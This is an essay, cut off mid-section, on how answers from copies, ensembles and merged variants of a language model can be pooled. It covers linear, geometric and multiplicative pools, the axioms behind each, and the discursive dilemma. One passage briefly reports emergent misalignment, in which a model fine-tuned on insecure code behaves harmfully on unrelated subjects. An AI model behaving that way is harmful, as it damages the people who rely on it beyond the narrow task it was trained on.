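# How copies, ensembles and merged AI models should reconcile conflicting beliefs

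## How can copies of one AI model come to disagree?

Reconciling the beliefs of copies or close variants of an AI model means combining their answers to a question into a single answer. Statisticians and philosophers have long studied related problems, such as how to combine the forecasts of several experts and how a committee can reach consistent views. Language models give the problem a new form because a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, show each copy different documents, retrain some of them, and even average their weights.

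Running many copies of a model is now common. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) listed several commercial products that did this, including xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and Anthropic's Claude Research. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes a much larger case from October 2026, a joint project with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research. In that project, 1,946 copies of the model GPT-Rosalind split the work of connecting mouse-brain data with the scientific literature and finished in 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing*. On the largest workload, the copies together cited more than 700 sources, while a single copy cited 11. Experts who compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing their origin preferred the many-copy version in 45 of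 60 judgments and the single-copy version in 10. Their preferences don't show whether the biology is right.

Suppose someone asks two copies of one model whether a certain drug will win approval this year. One gives a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.8. To make a decision based on both answers, that person could average them to get 0.55, but whether that is a good estimate depends on why the copies differ.

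### Weights, instances and chance

A language model consists of a fixed design and a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves, and ordinary use does not change them. An instance, or copy, is one running session of the model. All instances of a model share its weights, but each has its own context, which is the text it works from, including instructions, the user's messages, any documents it has found, and everything it has written so far.

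The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that each token of the context passes through the same weights, and the computation ends with a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the computation again. Every later token depends on the one drawn, so if an answer happens to begin with "Unlikely", that word affects the rest of the answer.

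Much of the disagreement between copies comes from context, the text each copy has been given. Beckmann and Butlin count the links through which earlier text reaches a single prediction in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta that they estimate is at most a twentieth the size of leading systems. At the 101st token there are 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers. Two instances with the same weights therefore do quite different calculations when they are given different text.

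### Credences and how to score them

A credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim. An instance with a credence of 0.8 in approval has a credence of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in refusal. Philosophers still argue over whether language models have beliefs in the full sense, but when combining answers, we can treat the probability an instance reports as its belief. A prior is the credence an agent has before it sees the evidence. If half of all drugs at this stage win approval, a reasonable prior is 0.5.

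The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or four to one. Odds are easy to update on evidence, because the new odds are just the prior odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, a prior of 0.5 that a drug will be approved means odds of 1. If a trial result is four times as likely for a drug that will be approved as for one that will be refused, the new odds are 1 × 4 = 4, which is a credence of 4/5 = 0.8. Each further, independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds again. With log-odds, the logarithms of the odds, the multiplication becomes addition, which is why people speak of adding up evidence.

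Calibration is measured over a set of claims. A model is well calibrated if, of 100 claims to which it gives 0.8, about 80 are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and the actual frequency of true claims, where claims are grouped by stated probability and each group is weighted by its size. If a model gives 0.8 to 100 claims, of which 70 are true, and 0.6 to another 100, of which 60 are true, its ECE is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to every claim on a list where half are true has an ECE of zero, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones.

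Scoring rules reveal this because they compare each forecast with what happened. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces one such rule, the Brier score, to a 1950 meteorology paper. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A forecast of 0.8 for a claim that turns out true scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, here −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. Lower is better for both. The two drug forecasts compare as follows.

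| Report | Odds | Log-odds | Brier score, approved | Brier score, refused | Log score, approved | Log score, refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | −0.85 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

Both rules are strictly proper, so an agent gets its best expected score only by reporting its real credence. An agent whose credence is 0.8 expects a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 if it reports honestly. If it rounds up to 1, it expects a worse score of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic score is infinite when an agent gives probability 0 to something that then happens.

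### Four reasons for a gap

The simplest explanation for 0.3 and 0.8 is chance. A model draws each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how likely it is to pick something other than the most probable token. Outputs can vary even at temperature 0, although *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing model outputs, treats that setting as deterministic because the software always takes the top token. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0 on two small, older models and got distinct outputs in about 24% of runs from gpt-4o-mini and 9% from llama3.1-8b. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run was different.

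Copies can word their answers differently and still reach the same verdict. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centric models, reports running each model three times on every benchmark, changing only the random seed (the number that starts off the random draws). Almost 90% of the results moved by less than one point. But a benchmark score can hold steady while individual answers change, because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. Forecasts of single events seem less stable. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several instances research the same question separately. Single runs were so unstable that performance varied noticeably even on a test of 1,610 questions.

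Averaging is the right treatment for noise, because accidental errors in opposite directions cancel. Alur and colleagues give an extreme case. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between forecasts of 0 and 1 has an average Brier score of 0.5 (lower is better), whether or not the event occurs. The mean of those forecasts, a constant 0.5, scores 0.25.

The instances may also have read different things. For example, one may have found the results of a successful trial and the other a report of side effects. Each instance's probability then reflects evidence that the other lacks, and averaging the two loses some of that evidence. The loss is easiest to see when the instances agree. If both start from a prior of 0.5, read separate and independent trial results, and arrive at 0.8, the average is 0.8. But anyone who had read both results would multiply the odds, 4 × 4 = 16, and arrive at 16/17,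 or about 0.94. If the two instances had read the same trial result, the second 0.8 would add nothing and the right answer would stay at 0.8. Both instances report 0.8 in either case, so the two cases can be told apart only by knowing where the reports came from.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, built a forecasting system on this principle. Their system obtains likelihoods (how probable the evidence would be under each possible outcome), and a fixed formula combines them with an explicit prior. The usual approach is to have a model read all the evidence together and produce one overall forecast. Given the same evidence, their system did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration across the models they tried.

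In practice, it is hard to separate disagreements caused by chance from those caused by different evidence. Alur and colleagues found that runs of their system diverged because of randomness, but also because runs missed key information or relied too heavily on a wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past). Each instance writes its own search queries, so a random difference in one query can give instances different articles, and therefore different evidence.

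Training can also make copies disagree. Developers usually start from a base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of texts. The difference between the new weights and the base weights is called the fine-tuning update, or task vector. Two variants with different updates may consistently assign probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 to the same answer, given the same evidence. Models can differ even when they are trained on identical data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with only the random seed changed, which altered some starting values and the order of the data. The spread between the resulting models was roughly twice the error bar researchers usually quote.

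A gap caused by the training seed is still noise, but it is fixed in the weights, so asking the same variant again will not remove it. Averaging over several trained variants might. Gaps caused by training data need different treatment. If one variant trained on clinical trial records and the other on drug advertisements, it makes sense to rely much more on the first, and neither averaging nor adding up does that unless someone supplies the right weighting. Training data can also cause emergent misalignment, discussed by Beckmann and Butlin, in which fine-tuning on something as specific as insecure computer code leads a model to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. It would be a mistake to give such a variant an equal vote.

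Finally, the instances may differ in what they value. Developers shape a model's values through training (Anthropic trains its Claude models towards a written constitution that describes a character and its values), and instructions in the context can shift them too. Two instances might both put the chance of approval at 0.3 and still recommend opposite things, because one gives priority to patients who have no other treatment and the other to avoiding side effects. Sharing evidence may not resolve their disagreement, and averaging their recommendations may serve neither aim.

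A model's values can also be mistaken for its beliefs. Alur and colleagues observed that language models hedge towards 0.5, giving perhaps 0.6 where 0.85 would be right, and they suspect that training on human approval causes this. If so, the reported probability partly reflects a preference for caution, and an outsider who sees only the 0.6 will assume the evidence is weak.

### Outputs, conversation, weights

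The simplest way to reconcile answers is to combine them in an ensemble, usually by voting or averaging. The answers can come from several models, which stay separate, or from several samples of one model. Alur and colleagues had ten instances forecast each of 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting skill. A single run had a Brier score of 0.1182 (lower is better), and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140, about 4% lower. The best AI systems have since probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

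Instances can also reconcile their beliefs in conversation, by reading and responding to each other's text. Products that split a task among many instances and then combine the results depend on some exchange of this kind. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes one such product. Since the release of the Kimi K2.6 model in April 2026, it has been able to run up to 300 instances at once and coordinate them without fixing their roles in advance.

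Whether reading the others' work helps seems to depend on what the reader does next. Alur and colleagues tried three kinds of supervisor, an instance that sees all ten forecasts and produces the final one. A supervisor that had to pick the best of the ten scored 0.1191, about the same as a single run. One that reasoned about the forecasts and chose its own number scored 0.1168, still worse than the plain mean, and its reasoning tended to overweight outliers. The most successful supervisor looked for points of disagreement, searched for facts that would settle them, and replaced the mean only when it reported high confidence in the change. It scored 0.1125. Its margin over plain averaging is small for 498 questions, but its lead over the two supervisors that didn't search suggests that new evidence helped more than further reflection.

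Weight merging combines several models into one by doing arithmetic on their weights. The simplest method averages two lists of weights number by number, with a merge coefficient that sets each parent's share. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) regard merging as a mainstream part of model development. A developer can use the MergeKit toolkit to combine two fine-tuned variants of an open base model such as Llama 3 or Qwen3. The merged model needs no more compute to run than either parent, whereas an ensemble has to run all its models. The shared base matters because fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance from it, so the variants stay close enough to average.

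Merging cannot resolve disagreements caused by chance or differences in context, however, because the copies have identical weights and averaging them changes nothing. It can only address disagreements where training has made the weights differ. Those disagreements, over training and values, are the ones for which a blind average is hardest to justify.

### One agent or several?

All this assumes that two instances are two parties, which philosophers dispute. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to one conversation and its memory, not to the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin also favour the model as it runs in a single conversation over the older alternatives, but they take seriously two further candidates based on character. On one of these, every stretch of text in which a given model maintains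 the same character belongs to one mind, even across separate conversations. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, cautions that a recognisable character does not establish identity, since different bearers can have the same character.

If each instance is a separate agent, credences of 0.3 and 0.8 are an ordinary disagreement, and neither instance need have made a mistake. If the agent is the model, or a character that spans its conversations, then one agent has two credences in the same claim, which is incoherent. That agent would buy a ticket worth a dollar if the drug wins approval for 80 cents and sell it for 30 cents, losing 50 cents whatever the regulator decides. A company that lets both instances trade on its account loses the same 50 cents whether they are one agent or two, so it has a reason to reconcile them either way. Separate agents with different values, however, may have no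 single standpoint to return to.

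## Which formula should combine their probabilities?

A company that wants a single credence from its two instances needs a pooling rule, a formula that turns several credences into one. If the instances report 0.3 and 0.8, the standard rules give answers from 0.55 to 0.87. Each rule is correct in some situation, so the choice depends on how the instances arrived at their reports.

### The candidates

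In the table, p₁ and p₂ are the two credences, o₁ and o₂ are the corresponding odds, w is the weight of the first instance, and π is the prior the instances shared.

| Rule | Formula | Result for 0.3 and 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | probability = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂ | 0.55 at equal weights |
| Geometric pool | odds = o₁^w · o₂^(1 − w) | 0.57 at equal weights |
| Multiplicative pool | odds = o₁·o₂ | 0.63 |
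| Prior-corrected product | odds = o₁·o₂·(1 − π)/π | 0.87 if π = 0.2 |

The linear pool is the ordinary average, so it combines probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 into 0.55. The geometric pool averages their log-odds, −0.85 and 1.39, and converts the mean of 0.27 back to a probability of 0.57. The two pools give similar results for moderate probabilities but differ more when one probability is extreme. For 0.5 and 0.99, the linear pool gives 0.745 and the geometric pool gives 0.91.

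The multiplicative pool adds the log-odds without dividing by two. Philosophers often call it upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". This rule combined two reports of 0.8 into 0.94 when the instances had read separate trial results. In both the geometric and the multiplicative pool, a report of exactly 0 makes the combined probability 0, unless the other instance reports 1, in which case the result is undefined. Both pools therefore work badly when instances round their credences to 0 or 1.

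The prior-corrected product can give a probability above both reports when both instances have found evidence in favour of approval. Suppose only one in five drugs at this stage wins approval, so both instances began at 0.2, or odds of 1/4. The instance now at 0.3 has odds of 3/7, so its evidence multiplied the odds by about 1.7. The instance now at 0.8 has odds of 4, so its evidence multiplied the odds by 16. Applying both factors to the prior gives 1/4 × 1.7 × 16 ≈ 6.9, or a probability of 0.87. If the prior had been 0.9, both instances would have found evidence against approval, and the same two reports would combine to 0.16.

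With many copies, the correction can reverse the answer. Suppose ten instances start from a prior probability of 0.2 for approval, read independent evidence and each arrive at 0.3. Multiplying their odds without a correction gives a probability of about 0.0002. Dividing by the prior odds nine times, so that the prior counts only once, gives 0.98. All ten found some evidence for approval, but without the correction, any report below 0.5 counts as evidence against it.

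### Where each rule is exactly right

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the conditions under which each rule returns the correct probability and checks the derivations by simulation.

Averaging is right when the reports describe different cases and only one applies. Suppose the user asked whether the drug would be approved without naming a country. One instance assumed the American regulator and got 0.3, and the other assumed the European one and got 0.8. If the user is equally likely to have meant either, the probability of a yes is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. If the user probably meant Europe, the 0.8 should get more weight.

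The same reasoning covers some disagreements over shared evidence. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) discuss the philosopher David Christensen's case of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Both saw the same bill and are equally good at arithmetic, so each answer deserves the same credence. If two instances read the same file and one misread it, but nobody can tell which, the equal-weight average of their credences is again 0.55. If one instance has read everything the other has and more, its credence should replace the other's instead of being averaged with it. Elkin and Pettigrew say the same of an intelligence chief who sees all the reports when each officer sees only some of them.

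Multiplying the odds is right when the instances have separate evidence about the same case. Each instance's odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of its evidence. If the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, their likelihood ratios multiply. The product o₁·o₂ then includes both ratios, but it also includes the prior odds twice. Dividing by the prior odds once gives the prior-corrected product. At a prior of 0.5 the prior odds are 1, so the plain multiplicative pool is exact.

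Two favourable trial results are correlated, since a good drug tends to produce both. The independence condition allows this correlation. It requires only that the results have no further connection, such as a shared laboratory error, once we know whether the drug will be approved.

When two instances report 0.8 after reading the same trial result, their combined probability should also be 0.8. The linear and geometric pools return 0.8, but the multiplicative pool does not. Repeated evidence therefore rules out multiplying, but doesn't help us choose between the two averages. If the instances read the same evidence but reported 0.3 and 0.8, they had different priors or at least one of them reasoned badly.

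Tammet and colleagues do find a situation in which the geometric pool in particular is the right formula. Suppose the instances have independent evidence and a prior of 0.5, but are overconfident, each reporting twice the log-odds its evidence supports. Halving each instance's log-odds corrects the overconfidence, and adding the halved values combines the evidence. The instance that reports odds of 4 should have reported 2, and the one that reports 0.43 should have reported 0.65. The product of the corrected odds is 1.31, which gives a probability of 0.57, the same as the geometric pool.

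These rules all apply only when the numbers are credences in the same claim. Suppose two instances each write a program, and the programs have a 0.3 and a 0.8 chance of passing their tests. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86 if failures are independent, but only 0.8 if the better program passes whenever the weaker one does.

### What the axioms pick out

The older approach is to list properties that a good rule should have and prove which rules have them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews the main results. One property is event-wise independence, meaning that the pooled probability of a claim depends only on the individual credences in that claim. Another is unanimity preservation, meaning that if all parties have the same opinion, the pooled opinion is the same. Theorems from the early 1980s show that linear pools are the only rules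 with both properties when there are more than two possibilities.

That proviso matters here because, for a single yes/no claim, the geometric pool also has both properties, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer 0.55 to 0.57. When the answer has three or more options, only the linear pool has both. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, one forecaster gives heavy rain 1/6, light rain 1/3 and no rain 1/2, while another gives them 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Although both give no rain 0.5, a geometric pool over the three options gives it about 0.515. A geometric pool over just rain and no rain gives it 0.5. The linear pool gives it 0.5 in either case.

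Dietrich and List (2014) prove in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* that independence and suitable forms of unanimity also require linear pooling for many lists of claims that leave out logical combinations such as "snow or wind". They defend independence partly on practical grounds, since it lets a group handle its claims one at a time and prevents anyone from changing the pooled probability of one claim by adding another to the list.

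But independence has drawbacks. It seems odd to ignore everyone's views on snow and on wind when pooling their credences in "snow or wind". (Premise-based pooling avoids this by pooling only the basic claims and deriving the rest.) Linear pooling also needs the same weights for every claim. A company might want one fine-tuned variant to count for more on medical claims and another on legal ones, but Dietrich and List point out that varying the weights by claim can make the pooled probabilities incoherent.

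Other axioms concern new evidence. Suppose an expert panel votes for the drug, and both instances accept that panels back 90% of the drugs that win approval and 30% of those that don't. The vote therefore triples the odds of approval. Both instances could update on the vote before pooling, or the company could pool 0.3 and 0.8 first and then update the result. Or only one instance might read about the vote before pooling. The table gives the final probability in each case. In the middle column, only the instance at 0.3 has read about the vote.

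| Rule | Both update, then pool | One updates, then pool | Pool, then update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Geometric | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Multiplicative | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The case in which both instances update shows where the linear row comes from. The vote triples each instance's odds, moving their probabilities from 0.3 and 0.8 to 0.56 and 0.92, which average 0.74. If the company averages first, it starts from 0.55, or odds of 1.22, and tripling those odds gives a probability of 0.79. The result therefore depends on whether the news arrives before or after the averaging, so anyone who controls the timing can influence it.

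External Bayesianity requires shared news to have the same effect whether it arrives before or after pooling. Geometric pools satisfy this. If the news multiplies each instance's odds by three, it also multiplies the pooled odds by three, because the weights sum to one. Some other rules satisfy the requirement too, and Dietrich and List consider the extra axioms that would exclude them technical and not very compelling.

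The multiplicative pool fails this test in the table because it counts the vote twice, although Elkin and Pettigrew say the whole multiplicative family satisfies external Bayesianity. The results differ because different credences are being pooled. In Elkin and Pettigrew's setting, instances would have credences in every combination of vote and approval. Learning the vote would rule out some combinations, and ruling them out again would change nothing. When instances exchange only their credences in approval, the pool can count the vote twice.

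Linear pooling almost always fails external Bayesianity. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a 1964 theorem by Albert Madansky, which says that a linear pool of two credences gives the same answer whether the parties pool or update first only if one party has all the weight, they agree on the probability of the news, or they agree on the probability of the claim given the news. But Elkin and Pettigrew aren't convinced that this is a defect. In our example the instances gave a favourable vote probabilities of 0.48 and 0.78. The second made the better prediction, so perhaps it should get more weight. Howard Raiffa showed that the order stops mattering if each weight is multiplied by the probability its holder gave to the news and the weights are then rescaled. A company that keeps its weights fixed cannot use this defence. With Raiffa's adjustment, the second instance's weight rises to 0.62 and the new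 weighted average is 0.79, the same as pooling first.

For cases where only one instance has the news, Dietrich and List replace external Bayesianity with a more suitable requirement, individualwise Bayesianity. It requires the pooled probabilities to be the same whether one party learns something privately before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative pools, with or without a fixed correction term, meet this requirement. If the group should also keep the common prior when nobody has learned anything, the correction term must cancel the surplus copies of the prior. For two instances and a yes/no claim, this gives the formula in the last row of the first table.

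The argument also undermines unanimity, since parties who each start from a low prior and reach 0.9 on private evidence should together go above 0.9. Dietrich and List conclude that geometric pooling suits groups with the same information and multiplicative pooling suits groups with separate information. They think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of reaching well-supported beliefs. That seems too strong, because averaging is exactly right when a question has two possible readings. Their verdict holds better when all the parties are judging the same, unambiguous claim.

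Elkin and Pettigrew describe another option, which is to return a set of probabilities, such as the range from 0.3 to 0.8, instead of a single number. A company that followed such a rule would buy a one-dollar bet on approval only for 30 cents or less and sell one only for 80 cents or more, so neither instance would think the company had made a bad trade. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, argue that pooling into sets commutes with more kinds of updating than any rule that returns a single probability. But the range doesn't tell the company what to do at a price of 60 cents, where the instances disagree about whether to buy or sell.

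### The cost of the wrong formula

Tammet and colleagues measured how much a wrong choice matters by simulating situations in which they knew the correct rule and comparing how much worse the others did. They used the logarithmic score, which they also express as a betting game. In each round, a bettor divides all their money between yes and no in proportion to the pooled probability, at even odds. With $100 and a pooled probability of 0.8, the bettor puts $80 on yes and $20 on no, and ends the round with $160 if the answer is yes or $40 if it is no. A gap of one bit between two rules means one bettor's money has doubled relative to the other's. The table shows the average loss per round, in bits, compared with a bettor who uses the correct probability.

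| Simulated situation | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The question has two possible readings | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, prior of 0.5 | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

In these simulations, the two kinds of average perform about equally well, but multiplying gives very different results from either. When the evidence is independent, a bettor who averages ends up after 100 rounds with about 1/478 of the money of one who multiplies. When the question is ambiguous, a bettor who multiplies loses money over time, while one who ignored both reports and always said 0.5 would break even.

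Neglecting the prior also worsens the result. When Tammet and colleagues set the prior at 0.3, the uncorrected product lost 0.056 bits per round compared with the corrected one.

Accuracy scores can hide the differences between these rules. The linear, geometric and multiplicative pools all exceed 0.5 in exactly the same cases, when the two reports add up to more than 1. For the linear pool, this is because the average of two numbers exceeds 0.5 when their sum exceeds 1. The multiplicative pool exceeds 0.5 when o₁·o₂ > 1, which means p₁·p₂ > (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂), and this simplifies to p₁ + p₂ > 1. The geometric pool takes the square root of o₁·o₂, which is above 1 in the same cases. A benchmark that counts an answer as yes whenever the pooled probability is above 0.5 will therefore give all three rules the same score.

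Real decisions often have other thresholds. Tammet and colleagues simulated a system that sends an answer for human review when the pooled probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss from releasing a faulty answer. With independent evidence and a ratio of 0.5, the rules did equally well. At 0.2, the multiplicative pool achieved the lowest possible avoidable cost, 0.165 per answer, and averaging raised it, in one case to 0.182. In the drug example, an investor who buys only above 0.6 would buy using the multiplicative pool, which gives 0.63, but not using either average.

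Using the prior-corrected product instead of the average can change the answer even when the decision threshold is 0.5. Reports of 0.3 and 0.6 average 0.45, but if the instances started from a prior of 0.2 and had independent evidence, the correct probability is 0.72.

The simulations assume that the designer knows which situation applies, including the prior and any overlap in the evidence. Tammet and colleagues don't study how to find this out, but they do test partial overlap. They gave two sources one shared observation and one private observation each, and tried multiplying both sources' log-odds by a common factor before adding them. A factor of 0.5 gives the geometric pool and a factor of 1 gives the multiplicative pool. (Forecasters use the term "extremizing" for pushing the averaged log-odds further from zero.) The best factor was 0.6, but it still lost 0.044 bits per round, half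 as much as averaging loses with fully independent evidence. The right adjustment depends on what the shared observation was in each round, so no fixed factor can provide it.

### Does it matter whom you ask first?

An instance might consult others one at a time and revise its credence after each, instead of a company collecting both reports and combining them. If the instance splits the difference each time, its final credence depends on the order of the reports. An instance at 0.4 that first meets a report of 0.8 moves to 0.6, and a report of 0.2 then brings it back to 0.4. In the reverse order, it moves to 0.3 and then to 0.55. Gardiner argues that this is a problem for views on which people who disagree should move towards each other, since the order in which evidence arrives shouldn't affect what it is reasonable to believe. Multiplying odds gives 0.4 in both orders.

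When all the reports concern one claim, the instance can easily fix this by remembering how many it has heard and giving the third credence a weight of one third. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) consider a harder case, in which the sources have opinions about different but connected claims. In their example, you are 40% confident that a candidate will win an election, and you read a columnist who is 80% confident. Another columnist then gives 60% to a different candidate in another race. Your credences in the two results are connected, so a change in one should affect the other.

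They assume that you spread the change by Jeffrey conditionalization, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. You first adopt a new credence in the claim you read about, then rescale everything else so that your credences given that claim, and given its negation, stay the same. In the example, you start with credences of 0.3 that both candidates win, 0.1 that only the first does, 0.2 that only the second does and 0.4 that neither does. The results depend on how you combine each columnist's number with your own.

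| Rule and order | First candidate wins | Second candidate wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplicative, either order | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Linear, first candidate's columnist first | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Linear, second candidate's columnist first | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The multiplicative pool works because it multiplies the four starting numbers by fixed factors. Your credences start in the ratio 3 : 1 : 2 : 4. The first columnist's 80% multiplies the two cases where the first candidate wins by 8 and the other two by 2. The second columnist's 60% multiplies the two cases where the second candidate wins by 6 and the other two by 4. After cancelling common factors, the result is 18 : 4 : 3 : 4, whichever columnist comes first.

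Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that no other rule guarantees this if the rule also has four properties:

- Pooling with a report of 0.5 gives a higher result the higher your own credence is.
- Two credences of 0.5 pool to 0.5.
- Small changes in a credence don't cause jumps in the result.
- Swapping the two credences makes no difference.

The linear and geometric pools have all four properties, so the only listed requirement they fail is the one about order.

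The paper acknowledges that these properties won't always be appropriate. Swapping the two parties' credences should change the result if one party is better informed. A rule that uses only the two credences also can't account for where they came from, which is a serious limitation for copies of one model. If both columnists relied on the same poll, multiplying their credences counts the poll twice, so the answer can be wrong even though it is the same in either order.

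The second property is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose two instances share a prior of 0.2 and independent evidence has moved each of them to 0.5. Their combined credence should be 0.8, which is what the prior-corrected product gives. That rule is also unaffected by order, because the correction is only another fixed factor. It fails the theorem's conditions only because it doesn't keep two credences of 0.5 at 0.5. So the theorem supports the plain multiplicative pool when 0.5 means having no evidence, but it excludes the correct rule when 0.5 is a conclusion drawn from evidence.

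Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, give conditions under which multiplying is the same as learning the other party's evidence. In their example, two people each privately toss a coin of unknown bias 20 times, and get 5 and 15 heads. Both began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Averaging their opinions about the bias gives a curve with two peaks, as if the coin were probably biased one way or the other. Multiplying gives a single peak at one half, which is what either person would believe after seeing all 40 tosses. If their common prior had not been uniform, they could have divided the product by it. This may be easier for copies of one model, because a developer can ask a fresh instance for its credence before it has read any documents.

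They also describe a general problem for rules whose result always falls between two different credences. Suppose you would adopt the credence of either of two experts if you heard only that one, and would average them if you heard both. Then hearing 0.8 from one expert must lead you to expect 0.8 from the other on average. Otherwise, the credence you expect to end up with would differ from the 0.8 you hold now. The same applies in reverse, so each expert's report is your best forecast of the other's. But a best forecast varies less than the thing it forecasts unless it is always right, and two quantities can't each vary less than the other. You must therefore be certain that the experts will never disagree. Multiplying, corrected for the prior, avoids the problem because its result can fall outside the range of the reports.

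The multiplicative pool, however, counts the same evidence again if the parties pool more than once. Suppose the two instances with separate trial results have pooled to odds of 16. If they pool again without learning anything new, they get odds of 256, or a probability of 0.996. Pettigrew and Weisberg note that the parties can cancel what they have already exchanged, but only if they keep a record of it. Instances that trade credences over several rounds would need such a record for every partner.

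### Treating each report as data

All these rules are shortcuts. A fuller method, which Dietrich and List trace to a 1974 paper by Peter Morris, is supra-Bayesian pooling. An observer treats the reports themselves as evidence and updates on the fact that one instance said 0.3 and the other 0.8:

new odds = prior odds × P(reports of 0.3 and 0.8, if the drug wins approval) / P(reports of 0.3 and 0.8, if it doesn't)

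The observer doesn't have to take the reports at face value. If an instance reports 0.8 for nearly every drug, that report is almost equally likely whether or not this drug wins approval, so it should barely change the observer's probability. If two instances usually copy their answers from the same news article, the second report adds little to the first. The observer's calculation reduces to the pooling rules under particular assumptions about the reports. For example, an observer who believes that both reports are calibrated, start from a common prior and rest on independent evidence will arrive at the prior-corrected product.

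Dietrich and List call the approach very natural, and perhaps even rationally required from a strict Bayesian standpoint, but they doubt that it is practical. The observer needs a probability for every possible combination of reports, both if the claim is true and if it is false, and it is unclear where these probabilities would come from or how a group could agree on them. Pettigrew and Weisberg add that the calculation can be very demanding even for someone who has them. They defend pooling as a simpler method that sometimes gives the same result.

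The first difficulty is somewhat smaller for copies of an AI model, because a developer can put thousands of questions with known answers to the same pair of instances and record the probabilities they give. If the pair gave roughly 0.3 and 0.8 on 200 similar questions and the answer was yes on 130 of them, 0.65 is a sensible estimate for the next one, and the developer needs no theory of how the instances reason. But as the number of instances grows, the record soon contains too few matching cases. Ten instances that each report to the nearest tenth can produce about 26 billion combinations of reports, most of which will never have occurred before. The developer must then assume something about how the instances' errors and evidence are related, which is the same information needed to choose a pooling rule.

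## What goes wrong when copies vote on connected claims?

Pooling rules combine credences in one claim at a time, but a research report makes dozens of claims, and some follow from others. If several instances each draft a report, and the combined report keeps every claim that most drafts accept, it can contradict itself even when each draft is consistent.

Developers already treat agreement between answers as a sign of truth. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) describes a training method in which one model answers the same question several times, and software splits the answers into single facts and groups the ones that match. The method rewards answers whose facts fall into large groups. *EdgeJury* (2026) describes a system of small models that checks each claim in a finished answer against the models' first drafts. A claim counts as consistent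 if at least three drafts support it and none contradicts it.

### Three consistent drafts, one contradiction

Suppose a drug will win approval if and only if its final trial succeeds and its factory passes inspection. Three instances investigate and reach these views.

| | Trial succeeds | Factory passes | Drug wins approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instance 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Instance 2 | yes | no | no |
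| Instance 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A report compiled by majority vote would predict a successful trial, a successful inspection and a refusal of approval. No instance has made a mistake in logic. The predictions conflict because each majority is a different pair: instances 1 and 2 on the trial, 1 and 3 on the factory, and 2 and 3 on approval.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described it in 1986 as a problem for courts. Most judges may find that a contract was valid, and most may find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, yet most may find the defendant not liable.

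### Why a cleverer vote doesn't help

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered four conditions on a voting rule:

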